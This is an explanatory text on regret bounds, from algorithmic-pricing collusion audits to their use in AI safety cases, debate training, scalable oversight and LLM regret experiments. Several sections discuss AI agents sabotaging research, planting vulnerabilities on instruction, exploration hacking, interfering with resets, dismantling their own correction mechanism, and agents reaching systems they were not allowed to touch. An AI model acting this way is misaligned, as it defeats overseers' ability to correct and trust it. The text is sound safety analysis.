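The 2025 paper points out that the optimizer would fail the audit because its calibrated regret does not vanish. The learner would pass, even though it earns just as much from the high prices. Customers therefore learn little from a pass about whether they are paying competitive prices, unless every seller in the market has passed. Hartline adds that regulators may struggle to tell a manipulator from a seller that sets prices badly. He concludes that they would have to act against both, which may be difficult in practice.

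### Enforcement and rival tests

The audit's designers propose it as a per se rule. Their 2025 paper compares it with other regulatory options and describes only one of them as already enacted, San Francisco's 2024 ban on automated rent-setting, which does not require measuring regret. The paper also discusses the US Department of Justice's 2024 lawsuit against RealPage, which sells pricing software to landlords. That case relies on the existing law on communication, since the department alleges that landlords used the software to share confidential information.

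*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, a preliminary draft by Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), develops a test that does not use regret. It assumes that an auditor can freeze a firm's pricing policy and find out what price it would charge in any situation. The auditor then maps how the firms' prices would lead from one situation to the next and looks for patterns typical of reward and punishment. For simulated Q-learning sellers, some of these patterns correlate strongly with a standard measure of collusive profit. Unlike a record of past prices, such an audit can show what the policy would do in situations that never arose.

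Regret-based audits also allow prices to move together, which can hide collusion. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (2026) describes a profitable scheme in which firms coordinate how their prices vary together, while each firm's prices, viewed alone, look the same as under competition. Tests for excessive prices cannot detect the scheme. Regret-based audits cannot distinguish it from an honest market either, because the coordination does not raise any firm's regret above the level in an honest market. The paper proposes that regulators instead estimate how many independent decision-makers a market contains, since firms that lawfully share the same software can produce the same price patterns as a conspiracy.

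## Regret bounds in arguments for AI safety

A pricing audit measures regret after the sales, but some AI safety researchers want to use a regret bound in advance, as one step in an argument that a system is safe to deploy if it keeps training while people use it. Christiano published the basic version in 2021, and researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have since built a more detailed argument on it. In both versions, the network must actually achieve low regret, and safety also depends on a good model to compare it with, an accurate training signal, and a setting in which single errors do little harm.

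### The low-stakes argument

Christiano calls a setting low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. This requires, for example, that AI systems cannot corrupt their own training or seize resources before developers can retrain them. He argues that developers with a good training objective then do not need to foresee every unusual situation. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but retraining on the new data corrects it, and the errors made in the meantime do little harm.

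The formal version uses three quantities:

- U[t](y) is the expected total utility if the system outputs y at step t and then makes aligned decisions, meaning the ones its developers would want, at every later step.
- ρ is the largest difference that the choice of a single output can make to this utility.
- k is the retraining delay. The system's decision at step t + k can draw on all data up to step t.

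The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of an aligned model's over T decisions, where O(…) means "at most a constant times".

Suppose aligned decisions throughout would be worth 100. The system's first decision costs 0.6, so the total would be 99.4 if every later decision were aligned. The second is as good as the aligned one, and the third costs 0.5, which leaves 98.9. The whole shortfall of 1.1 is the sum of the costs of the separate decisions. For k = 1, the general argument runs as follows:

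1. Let y[t] be the system's output at step t, and y*[t] the output of an aligned model in the same situation.
2. Aligned decisions at every step would give U[0](y*[0]). The utility actually achieved is U[T](y[T]).
3. U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]), because both describe the system's real decisions up to step t followed by aligned ones.
4. Now add up the differences U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]) over all steps. By step 3, neighbouring terms cancel, and only U[0](y*[0]) − U[T](y[T]) remains.

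The total shortfall is therefore a sum of losses, one per decision, so a regret bound can apply to it. If the training method has regret of order ρ√T against the aligned model on these losses, the argument is complete. Christiano expects essentially the same argument to work for longer delays.

This sum also accounts for reactive environments. Each U[t] includes a decision's lasting effects, so the comparison is with what would have happened if the aligned model had made every decision, as in policy regret. But this loss is much harder to measure than a count of the day's mistakes.

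With ρ = 1 and the constant set to 1, the gap is k√T, and the most the system could lose is T. As a share of that maximum, the gap is:

| Retraining delay | 10,000 decisions | 1,000,000 decisions | 100,000,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| k = 100 | 100% | 10% | 1% |

Some learners can do better. Hedge's bound grows only with the square root of the delay k, so over a million decisions the gap at k = 100 would be on the order of 1 per cent instead of 10.

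The percentages fall as T grows, but the gap itself rises. At k = 1 it is 1,000 units after a million decisions and 10,000 after a hundred million. This growth is acceptable if the value at stake grows with the number of decisions, as it does when each decision is a separate small job. But if a total of 5,000 units of damage would be a disaster, however long it took to build up, the bound rules it out only for the first 25 million decisions.

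Christiano thinks low-stakes settings can still be dangerous. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still gradually ruin such a world if people could not understand what each step did. He uses the low-stakes setting to separate the research problem of finding a good objective from that of preventing catastrophes.

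### A safety case built on debate

A safety case sets out the reasoning and evidence for believing that a particular use of a system is safe. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline one for an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that developed it. The main danger they consider is sabotage, such as faked results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, and sends out something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre.

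The developers train the agent by debate. Two AI systems argue about whether an answer is correct, a judge decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The judge is a person or a model that imitates one. The hope is that, with a well-designed protocol, honest answers are the best strategy even on questions that people could not settle alone. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could do much better by changing its policy.
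2. Near such an equilibrium, the system errs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. A system with an error rate of ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Only online training supports the third claim. Debates also cover the agent's actions during deployment, and the developers retrain the model on the results every k steps. A model that behaved well only until its initial training ended would therefore face the same training pressure afterwards. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues use the regret bound to make this more precise, giving a version of the overall claim in which the shortfall is O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

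The first term is Christiano's. The second covers the errors that remain even if debate training works as intended, and it corresponds to the best-in-class loss in Hedge's guarantee. With ρ = 1, k = 1, a million decisions, an ε′ of 1 per cent and constants of 1, the first term is 1,000 units and the second is 10,000. Over a longer deployment, the first term becomes negligible per decision, but the second stays at 0.01 units per decision.

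For the fourth claim, Buhl and colleagues estimate how many bad actions sabotage would take and argue that the agent cannot take that many in one run. Suppose sabotage takes ten bad actions, a run has 1,000 actions and ε is 0.1 per cent. If errors were independent, the chance of ten or more in a run would be about 1 in 9 million. But an agent that intended sabotage would not spread its errors at random. Over 1,000 runs, an average error rate of 0.1 per cent allows 1,000 bad actions, which is enough for ten in each of 100 runs. The argument therefore requires a limit on the error rate within every run, which a regret bound for the whole deployment does not provide.

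Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop errors from adding up across runs. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they use the same underlying model. They also propose putting each finished paper through several more debates and using it only if it passes them all. If each debate independently missed a false paper 10 per cent of the time, five debates would all miss it once in 100,000 cases. But a paper that exploited a bias common to all the judges could pass all five.

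The sketch expresses doubt that it is "currently possible to make a strong alignment argument" on this basis. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training cannot reinforce them. Nobody yet knows how to rule this out reliably. It would also undermine the analogy with bandit algorithms such as EXP3, whose bounds depend on the algorithm trying each option with a known probability. A model that can decide what to try is not guaranteed to meet that condition.

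### Whether an aligned model is in the class

Low regret is useful here only if the training process can find a model that would make aligned decisions. Dai raised this in his discussion with Christiano. He wrote that the bounds in the literature are all relative to a class of hypotheses, but in practice people care about performance relative to the ground truth, so someone also has to show how well the class performs.

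Christiano agreed, and gave two kinds of support for the claim that a good hypothesis exists. Some of the necessary tasks do not become harder as models become more sophisticated, so developers can test in advance whether models can do them. For the rest, he would assume that the system can do something with a large impact on the world, and argue that the tasks needed to do it safely are not much harder. He did not expect the finished argument to be fully formal.

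Dai also asked how anyone could derive a bound without knowing the size of the class. Christiano had said that he did not have an explicit set of hypotheses in mind. Saying that a model can learn to do something means, roughly, that it competes with a set containing a hypothesis that does it. An explicit count would not help much. A network with a billion parameters of 16 bits each has up to 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so ln N is about 11 billion. With full feedback, Hedge's bound for this class does not rule out any level of regret until about 5.5 billion rounds have passed, and it takes about 55 trillion rounds to guarantee an average regret of at most one percentage point per round. Networks of this size can learn new tasks from far less data, but the count of settings does not explain why.

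Under bandit feedback, the number of options appears outside the logarithm in the standard bound as well as inside it, and Dai pointed out that a learner would then need an exponential number of trials. Christiano replied that this outer factor measures how hard it is to find good outputs by exploration, which need not depend on the number of hypotheses. Expert demonstrations would reduce it further. He also thought developers could test experimentally whether exploration was working, so this step would not need a proof.

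The comparator in Christiano's derivation also has to improve as the system does, because it is an aligned model that is competitive with the current system. Ordinary regret uses a fixed comparator. Christiano suggests comparing the system with the best way of transforming its own current model, which similar methods can handle. Another option is to compare it with the single most capable aligned model at the end of training, though he expects that to be somewhat harder.

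Vanessa Kosoy, another AI alignment researcher, described a risk that can arise when no hypothesis is good enough. She was discussing a different regret bound, a candidate for a formal definition of alignment, which assumes that the AI can accurately model its user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex for the AI, the bound guarantees nothing, but the AI might still model some of them well enough to exploit them. Kosoy worries that such a system could be powerful enough to cause catastrophic damage but not powerful enough to know that it shouldn't.

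Hedge's inequality would still hold in this situation, but it would compare the AI with the best of several wrong models of the user.

Kosoy proposed a second condition that limits how much worse the AI can make things than a fairly safe baseline policy would. The condition compares two plans. One follows the baseline until some event S, then switches to the policy that is best in the user's judgment. The other follows the AI until S, then makes the same switch. The AI's "dangerousness" for S is the expected utility of the first plan minus that of the second.

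The switch lets dangerousness account for lost opportunities. Suppose an AI gives good service today but destroys records that a better system could use next year. If S is the arrival of that system, the baseline plan might be worth 100 and the AI's plan 60, which gives a dangerousness of 40 even though nobody has noticed any harm yet. This resembles protecting a trusted baseline, but it also counts long-term effects.

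Kosoy thought that an AI could meet this condition even without a good model of the user, by following the baseline whenever it could not establish that another action was safe. She was less sure about systems that rely on debate, because even an AI that is confident of how a user will answer a question cannot be certain that no rebuttal would change the answer.

### Errors in the training signal

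Christiano first assumes that developers can compute U[t] exactly, then acknowledges that they cannot, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. He therefore asks only that the system do as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, so the guarantee no longer covers every possible sequence.

A signal with random errors can be enough if the errors average out to zero. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that would have reduced the loss on recent examples. Its theory allows noisy estimates of the loss as long as they are right on average. Systematic errors do not cancel out. If the scores can overrate the system and underrate the aligned model by up to δ each on every decision, they can hide a further shortfall of up to 2δT over T decisions. With δ = 0.01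 and a million decisions, that is 20,000 units, twenty times the 1,000 that the regret bound allows at k = 1.

Buhl and colleagues make the same distinction for human judges. Random mistakes should average out during training, but mistakes caused by bias or emotion may not. They suggest testing judges on questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems, but note that the results may not carry over to questions nobody can check. They expect getting reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts of the safety case.

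Christiano points out that developers can check a random sample of decisions and still get a regret bound for all of them, with a larger constant. If they check 1 per cent of a million decisions, a bound of √T limits regret on the 10,000 checked decisions to 100 units, which scales up to 10,000 units for the whole million. Checking every decision would give a bound of 1,000 units. The system must not be able to tell which decisions will be checked, or its good behaviour on those would be no evidence about the rest.

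Sometimes the learner gets no score for its own output. *No-Regret Language Generation* (2026) studies a generator that sees demonstrations from an unknown language but never learns whether what it produces is valid. If one candidate language explains all the demonstrations, the generator's mistakes can be counted by comparing its output with that language. If the demonstrations contain errors and no candidate fits them all, there is no correct answer to compare with. The generator must then do at least as well in the long run as every candidate language, judged on the demonstrations and the generated examples together. For a chat assistant trained on imperfect examples, this second kind of guarantee would not establish whether its answers were right.

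### Keeping the stakes low

The bound takes ρ and k as given, so someone has to show separately that both are small. For the debate safety case, this depends largely on the datacentre's isolation. In several incidents in 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems they were not supposed to touch. These incidents show that developers cannot assume a system is isolated merely because they intended it to be, though they do not show that a datacentre with no external connection would fail.

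An error can also change k. Christiano describes the harder case, in which a model fails in a new situation by deciding to dismantle the mechanism meant to correct it. Retraining then never happens, so the delay is effectively infinite. A single such decision can ruin everything that follows, so ρ is no longer small either.

Dividing a large task into small decisions doesn't by itself lower the stakes. Another participant in the discussion objected that several small decisions can go wrong together. Suppose five copies of a system vote on each step, and each copy errs 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority errs about 0.9 per cent of the time. If a shared weakness makes them all err on the same steps, the majority errs 10 per cent of the time, as often as a single copy.

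The same participant argued that the value of a system's behaviour is often not a sum of separate scores. One wrong character can crash a program, and a second then does no further damage. Christiano's U[t] can represent this by assigning the loss of the whole program to the first wrong character and no loss to the second. But ρ is then the value of a working program rather than of a single character, so the setting is low-stakes only if no single program matters much. The scores may also fail to guide learning. If a system must get three things right to gain anything, and currently gets none right, fixing only one of them does not raise its score.

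### Neural networks and convex losses

The √T bound for stochastic gradient descent requires the loss to be a convex function of the parameters, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The slope at the current setting then limits how much better any other setting could be. Each step downhill reduces the distance to a better setting whenever the current excess loss is large compared with the step size. Since this distance cannot fall below zero, the total excess loss is limited, and a suitable step size keeps it on the order of √T.

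Neural networks do not have convex losses. A loss curve might have two valleys, with losses of 0.3 and 0 at the bottom. The slope at the bottom of the first valley is zero, so a learner that settles there stays there. After a million rounds its regret is 300,000, even though the data has not changed.

Christiano recognizes that this invalidates the proof, but he does not expect it to undermine the argument. He reasons that if training cannot find the best settings, this limits aligned and unaligned models alike. He would therefore compare the system with the best model that training can find. He calls the case for a regret bound against that model heuristic but apparently valid. The comparison also requires an aligned model to be about as easy to find as an unaligned one, which he notes any satisfactory approach to alignment has to establish anyway. He considered the experiments he knew of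 broadly consistent with networks having low regret in practice, and said he would revise his view if new evidence contradicted it.

### Measuring the regret of language models

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* measured regret directly in large language models whose parameters stayed fixed during the experiment. In each round, the researchers put the losses from all earlier rounds into the prompt and asked the model for its probabilities of choosing each action. They told it to use the history, but not how, and did not ask it to minimize regret. The results therefore concern how a fixed model adapts to information in its prompt, and are at most indirect evidence about online training.

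The main tests had two actions with losses from 0 to 10. The losses were random, or followed a straight line or a wave. The researchers looked for low regret in two ways:

- They checked whether average regret fell in more than half of the rounds.
- They fitted total regret to a power of the number of rounds. An exponent below 1 suggests that average regret is falling towards zero.

GPT-4 passed in most cases over short runs, and sometimes had lower regret than standard no-regret algorithms. For runs of 500 rounds, the researchers used GPT-4o and replaced the full history with each action's total loss. The fitted exponents were:

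| Losses | GPT-4o | Follow-the-regularized-leader | Follow-the-perturbed-leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, uniform | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Random, Gaussian | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Straight line | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Wave | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |

The other two columns show standard no-regret algorithms, and the first, in the form used here, is closely related to Hedge. If regret grows as T^0.85, halving the average regret takes about 100 times as many rounds, compared with four times as many if it grows as √T. The evidence for GPT-4o was also weaker in two rows. The p-value was 0.5 in the regression for the straight line and 0.09 in the trend check for the wave, both above the usual limit of 0.05.

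GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo did worse on two other sequences. In one, the better action alternated from round to round, with some noise in the losses. Tossing a coin each round would give almost no regret on this sequence. In the other, the action to which the model gave the higher probability got a loss of 10 and the other action got 0. Over 20 repetitions of each sequence, statistical tests could not reject the hypothesis that the two models' regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds.

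Results also depended on how the prompt presented the past. On a sequence that alternated for a while and then stopped alternating, GPT-4 had negative regret when it saw every past loss, but much higher regret than the standard algorithms when it saw only their totals. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (2025) follows this up in repeated games, varying whose past actions the agents see and whether they receive past payoffs or regret. Any bound for such an agent would have to cover the program that writes its prompts as well as the model.

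*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* states that it does not aim to settle whether language models are no-regret learners, and its tests could not do so. A learner whose average regret is 0.3 + 1/t after t rounds would pass both tests, because the average falls in every round and the fitted exponent is slightly below 1, but its average regret never drops below 0.3. A guarantee must also cover every sequence of losses. With two actions and losses of only 0 or 10, there are about 10^301 possible sequences of 500 rounds, and an opponent can look for the ones on which the model does worst. The adaptive sequence in the experiment was a simple attempt to do this, and it exposed a failure.

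The paper offers a possible explanation for the good results. If people choose the action with the lowest total loss, subject to some random error, a model that learns to imitate them from a large amount of text will do roughly the same. Follow-the-perturbed-leader works similarly, adding random noise to each action's total loss and picking the action with the lowest result. The explanation is hypothetical because companies do not publish these models' training data.

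The paper also proposes training a model directly on its regret, without labels for the correct action. It proves that minimizing this loss in a model with a single self-attention layer can produce a known no-regret algorithm, and models trained this way had low regret on both sequences where GPT-4 failed. *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model* (2026) extends the method to swap regret, aiming to guarantee equilibrium when several such agents interact. It also cites recent work in which language models without special training still struggle with simple decision tasks of this type. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old models, so their exponents are weak evidence about current ones. The proofs about special training apply to networks far smaller than either.

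### A target rate instead of regret

Another approach avoids the comparator class by setting a limit on harm directly. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, let the operator choose a target α for the average rate of violations. An agent proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. Weaker AI systems, the overseers, score them too, and each action receives a penalty for how much its scores differ from those of a safe baseline action. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, and then updates λ:

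new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α),

where ℓ is the loss that followed and η is a step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so 19 safe actions cancel one violation. The rule that kept a forecast's coverage at 90 per cent worked in the same way.

The proof assumes that the baseline action has zero loss in every situation and that the overseers' scores always distinguish other actions from it. Above some level λ̄ the system then always chooses the baseline, so λ can never rise far beyond λ̄, and the increases must nearly balance the decreases. If λ starts at λ₀, the average loss over n actions is at most

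α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / n,

whatever situations arise. With λ̄ = 3, λ₀ = 0 and η = 0.1, the second term is 31 percentage points after 100 actions and 0.3 after 10,000. This is an absolute limit, unlike a regret bound, and the assumption about the baseline makes it possible. It is a stronger form of realizability, since the operator must know in advance which action is harmless.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real programming problems. For each problem, an agent wrote three patches with different amounts of effort, and in about half the cases the researchers secretly told it to plant a vulnerability in the most thorough one. The least thorough patch was the safe baseline.

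| | Chosen patches with a planted vulnerability | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates stayed close to the targets, but the system solved considerably fewer problems. It could adjust λ correctly because the researchers knew which patches they had sabotaged. An operator would have to find out, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that labels are often infrequent or come from a judge that makes mistakes. The effect of random noise in the labels fades over time, but a consistent bias of up to σ can permanently raise the limit by σ. They also say that the method is not well suited to extremely rare catastrophes. A target of 5 per cent limits the average rate of violations but not the severity of the worst one.

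The second test used text adventure games, with a language model counting the ethical violations in each available action. Some situations offer no harmless choice, so an action's loss was the number of violations beyond those of the least bad action available. That least bad action was the baseline, so the baseline had zero loss by definition. If every available action involves at least three violations, an agent that commits three has no loss, even if its own earlier choices led to that situation.
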